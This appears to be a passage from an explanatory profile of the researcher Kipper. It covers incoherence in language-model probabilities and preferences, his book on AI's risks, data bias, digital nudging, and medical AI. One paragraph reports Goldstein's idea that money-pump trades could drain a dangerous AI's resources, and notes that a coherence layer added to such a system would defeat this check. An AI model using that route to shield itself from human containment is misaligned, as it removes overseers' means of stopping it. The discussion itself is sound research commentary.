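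Suppose a model prefers each of three direct flights to a flight with two stops by a wide margin, but has narrow, circular preferences among the direct ones. If each arrow counts in proportion to its majority, the first cut separates the flight with stops from the other three. The user can then see that only the order of the direct flights was in doubt. Any ranking of those three overrules at least one of the model's majority preferences, so the layer can't make the model coherent without changing some of its choices.

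The proposed layer challenges the practical importance of Goldstein's result but does not refute it. He argued that a next-word predictor is incoherent when people take its most likely or randomly sampled answers at face value, and an LLM with this layer added is a different system. The paper's abstract gives no figures for how well the layer works or how much computation the extra sampling requires.

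### What later tests found

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar have since measured the problem in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). They used 365,100 queries to ask 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. In the basic test, they asked each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. In the rain example this would be 0.05, or ten cents on two one-dollar bets.

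The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

In their tests, averaging up to five answers to the same question improved coherence only modestly, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. If a model always answers 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the averages are still 0.6 and 0.5. Most of this model's incoherence therefore doesn't seem to come from the spread of confidence that Goldstein described, and a rationality layer that only averaged samples would leave most of it in place. A layer could also move the answers to the nearest coherent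 set, such as 0.55 and 0.45. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper promise coherent probabilities in their abstract but don't explain how the layer calculates them.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 possible events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence. This supports Goldstein's suggestion that a model may be coherent within a single conversation. It is also an easy alternative to a separate layer when someone knows all the related questions in advance, but Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for forecasts that way.

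Developers could also try to train incoherence out of the model. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses the losses from Dutch books as a training objective, with an adversary that learns to place the bets. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes similar penalties for incoherent probabilities and preferences, and contrasts them with the method of Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, which corrects a model's outputs afterwards. Correcting outputs in a separate layer has the advantage of working on models that people can't retrain.

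Coherence does little to guarantee that a model is right or good. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Andrews also notes that a model that satisfies every axiom of rational choice acts on some set of beliefs and goals, but both "could be terrible". Good values don't guarantee rational choices either. *LLM Rationality* reports that training models towards the values people want reduces but does not eliminate their failures to act on those values.

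Goldstein suggested that incoherence could be useful. If AI systems are always open to money pumps, humans might stop a dangerous one by using such trades to take away its resources. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper see the same weakness as a danger and want to remove it. If their layer works, it also weakens Goldstein's plan, since anyone who wanted to protect a dangerous system could add the layer to it.

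## What does he say about the risks and benefits of AI for society?

Kipper expects AI to change society drastically, and thinks it is partly up to people whether the change is good. He argued this in *Künstliche Intelligenz: Fluch oder Segen?* (*Artificial Intelligence: Curse or Blessing?*), a 95-page book published in March 2020 by the German publisher Metzler, which lists it as popular science.

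In the book, Kipper explains how modern AI works and what it could already do, then turns to its effects on weapons, medicine, science and working life. He answers the question in his title conditionally. He predicts great upheavals, explains what would make them welcome, and discusses what people can do to steer them. In his summary of the book, he describes AI as already a fixed part of life, though it often works out of sight. That was a fair description in early 2020, more than two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

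In the second chapter, *Was KI ist, wie sie funktioniert und was sie kann* (2020) (*What AI Is, How It Works and What It Can Do*), Kipper thinks it is fairly easy to say what makes an intelligence artificial. Natural intelligence belongs to living things that arose through natural processes, above all natural selection. An AI is an intelligent system that a human or another AI created.

This definition is only about where a system came from. It doesn't limit what an AI is made of or how capable it can become, and it leaves open what intelligence is, the question Kipper took up in his paper on data compression. Engineers sometimes produce a program by repeatedly generating thousands of random variants and keeping the best. Much of the design comes from selection, but the engineers set up the process, so the program still counts as artificial. An exact digital copy of a human brain is harder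 to classify, because people would have made the copy but natural selection shaped the original.

### Biased data

Kipper called his third chapter "Risks and Opportunities, Values and Biases". He made his clearest statement on bias in his 2019 interview with the University of Rochester. He said that an artificial neural network needs a lot of training data, that the data reflect the racial and gender biases of the society that produced them, and that the network then perpetuates those biases.

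If a company trains a network on past hiring decisions in which its managers passed over qualified women, the network learns to do the same. Deleting each applicant's sex from the files may not help, because a CV contains other clues, such as membership of a women's football team.

Kipper was also worried that "we might not even notice". He said people tend to think of machines as neutral, or even "beautifully objective", when machines are also a product of the information they get. An applicant who suspects that a manager is prejudiced may complain, but may accept a rejection from a computer.

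His explanation covers bias that comes from the data, but designers can also introduce bias through their choice of what a system should predict. For example, a program that judges how ill patients are by how much a hospital has spent on them will underrate the illness of those who could not afford treatment. This would happen even if the spending records were perfectly accurate, so better data would not fix it.

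### Work, superintelligence and digital minds

The fourth chapter is titled "The End of Work and Its Consequences". Neither his summary of the book nor the publisher's includes a forecast of how many jobs would disappear or how soon, so it is unclear how literally he meant the title. In late 2026, the evidence on whether AI was reducing the number of jobs for young people was still mixed.

In the fifth chapter, Kipper paired superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task, with *Wertharmonie* ("harmony of values"). This is apparently his term for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that fit human values. Including the chapter in so short a book shows that he considered the subject important enough for general readers in 2020, but not how likely he thought superintelligence was or how he thought people could achieve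 this harmony. In late 2026, researchers still had only imperfect methods for aligning AI systems.

The last main chapter is "The Digitisation of the Mind and the Future of Humanity". If someone copied a person's mind into a computer, a natural question would be whether the copy was still that person. Kipper had already written a paper on personal identity, though his summary of it doesn't mention computers. He observed that in the vast majority of imagined cases, people can conceive both that someone is the same person and that he or she is not. He explained this by saying that the concept of a person is conditional. If there are mental substances, such as souls, they make someone the same person over time, but there can still be persons if there are none.

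This means that imagining a digital copy of a person would not be enough to settle whether she had survived. The copy might have all her memories and still be someone else if souls exist and hers did not move to the copy. It is unclear from either summary whether Kipper drew this conclusion in the book.

### Are nudges easy to resist?

Kipper has published two papers on the less futuristic risk that digital technology could weaken people's control over what they do. Both concern nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding options or changing incentives much. De Marco and Douglas (2023) give two standard examples in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. A cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level so that more people will choose it, and a driving licence form registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box to opt out.

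In "Irresistible Nudges, Inevitable Nudges, and the Freedom to Choose" (2021), Kipper examined two arguments by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that nudges can have only minor effects on freedom and autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein, who made nudging popular among policymakers, defend libertarian paternalism, the view that governments may steer people towards better choices as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. They argue that people can easily resist nudges. They also argue that nudges are inevitable, so a government that uses them on purpose makes no relevant difference.

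Kipper argued that both fail. His abstract doesn't explain his reasoning, but it lists what he thought could change nudging's effect on freedom. Progress in information technology might make nudges more effective, more closely tailored to individuals and more common, and might expose more people to them. In a 2023 chapter, "Nudging and Freedom: Why Scale Matters", he called using such nudges "large-scale nudging" and described digital environments as ideal for it. He argued that it could compromise people's freedom by undermining their control over their actions.

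An invented example shows why scale might matter. Suppose a cafeteria puts cake at eye level, and this changes what a customer buys on one visit in twenty. If she eats there once a week, the nudge changes two or three of her choices a year. Now suppose that apps on her phone nudge her fifty times a day. At the same success rate, they change about 900 choices a year. If the software also learns that she spends more when she is tired, and this raises its success rate to one in four, it changes over 4,500 choices a year.

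She could have refused any one of these offers. But the people who run the software now influence a large share of what she does each day, and it would be odd to call the effect on her freedom minor just because each nudge was weak. This is a problem for the argument from easy resistance, which draws a conclusion about nudging as a whole from the weakness of single nudges.

Facing many nudges can also make each one harder to resist. According to the philosopher Yashar Saghai, whose account De Marco and Douglas discuss, people can easily resist a nudge only if they can notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers, and their circumstances don't make this a serious effort. Someone who faces fifty nudges a day, many of them timed for when she is tired, may not meet these conditions.

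Saghai also thinks that an influence has to be easy to resist to count as a nudge. Kipper's concern about control would still apply to irresistible digital influences, whatever they are called. A defender of nudging could reply that such influences aren't nudges, but then a defence of nudges might not cover what the apps do.

De Marco and Douglas offer better support for Kipper's position. They count him among the writers who think that if a nudge is hard to resist, that is a significant reason not to use it, and they find some version of this view plausible. But they reject the common assumption that people can easily resist a nudge only if they can easily notice it.

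In one of their cases, a chief executive called Giovanni secretly has expensive, unhealthy snacks placed at eye level in the company cafeteria so that his staff will buy them. Jacob has avoided such food for years, so he just looks for something healthier. Liliana is on a diet and feels tempted, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and that each exception makes the next one easier, and she leaves the snack. Both resist Giovanni's plan, although neither knows about it or could easily have found out.

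If this is right, hiding a digital nudge does not by itself make it irresistible, and people with settled habits may be fairly safe from it. But De Marco and Douglas limit their conclusions to individual nudges, while Kipper's argument is about many at once. Liliana's trick works well at lunch, but it would work less well if she had to repeat it all day, or if the software had learned when she was least likely to bother.

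### Are nudges inevitable anyway?

Thaler and Sunstein's other argument starts from the fact that people always choose in some setting, which influences what they choose. Nobody can avoid this influence, however much they care about freedom. Sunstein (2024) has restated the argument with everyday examples. Every shop has a layout, so customers see some products first, and every menu has to list its dishes in some order. Television viewers choose channel 2 or 3 more often than channel 150 or 200, even though switching takes almost no effort.

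It's hard to deny that some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that any particular influence is. A shop has to put something at eye level, but it doesn't have to study each customer to find out what she can't resist. If the owner arranged the shelves by drawing lots, the layout would still affect what people bought, but nobody would be steering them. So pointing out that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify influence that is deliberate and highly effective, which is the kind Kipper is worried about.

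Sunstein also replies that some designs promote what he calls navigability, meaning that they help people find what they want. He thinks the ethical objections to these designs are much weaker and might disappear, provided that people can trust the designers who say this is their aim. This is a good defence of clear road signs and simple forms. It is a weaker defence of a company that earns more when its users stay longer or spend more, since they have reason to doubt that helping them is its only aim.

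Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, defends nudging by governments. Critics object that nudging lets some people impose their will on others, which Schmidt calls alien control. He replies that a society can avoid this if its nudges are suitably transparent and under democratic control. His defence is compatible with Kipper's worry about digital nudging, because private companies do much of that nudging without democratic control.

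Personalised nudges are also harder to make transparent. Anyone in a cafeteria can see where the cake is, and a journalist can write about it. Yeung (2019), in *‘Hypernudge’*, contrasts such static nudges with techniques that search large datasets for correlations nobody would otherwise observe, and use them to direct people's attention and decisions. Two users of the same app may see different offers, and neither can tell why from the screen. A regulator would need access to the company's data and software to check these offers.

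The weakest point in Kipper's case is probably the evidence on how well nudges work. Studies have often found modest effects, though default options such as automatic registration commonly have substantial ones. Government nudge units have achieved much smaller effects than the academic literature reports. If digital nudges are no more effective, people may have little to fear even from large numbers of them, because many would fail or push people in different directions.

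This evidence doesn't refute Kipper's claim, because he argued only that large-scale nudging could compromise freedom. But it does mean that the danger depends on personalisation making nudges much more effective than they have usually been. He ended the 2023 chapter by sketching what could prevent the development and use of such nudges, which suggests he thought people could still avoid the danger.

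### Medicine, cars and language models

Kipper's work on medicine focuses more on benefits. In the 2020 introduction for orthopaedic surgeons, Kipper, Thomas Myers and their co-authors wrote that medical AI needs large data sets, powerful computers, cloud computing and open-source development of algorithms. They reported that AI was already affecting how orthopaedic surgeons read images, predicted risks and made clinical decisions, and how payment models accounted for individual patients.

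They also urged surgeons to take ownership of AI and use it to improve care, rather than treat it as somebody else's job, as doctors once did with the business side of medicine. AI might reduce medical mistakes and some of the causes of burnout among doctors, but its ethical use and regulation raised unresolved problems, and it was unclear whether it was clinically better than traditional statistics. That last doubt is useful because a hospital gains little from a neural network that predicts complications no better than a simple formula its doctors can check. Most of the article's advice concerns surgical practice, so it is weak evidence of Kipper's own views. In the same year he wrote about the ethics in a piece for *Orthopedics Today*, "What Ethical Limitations are Associated with Artificial Intelligence?"

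He has also written a chapter called "The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars", for a 2022 collection on ethics and technology, and a German article, "Wir müssen über Sprachmodelle reden" ("We Need to Talk About Language Models", 2023). Kipper's publication list has no summary of either. In the 2019 interview, he talks about self-driving cars only to discuss how they locate themselves, so his views on accidents and who should be held responsible for them are unclear. His position on language models is clearer from his later work with Chadwick and Kahng, in which they share a concern that people could exploit incoherent models acting as agents.
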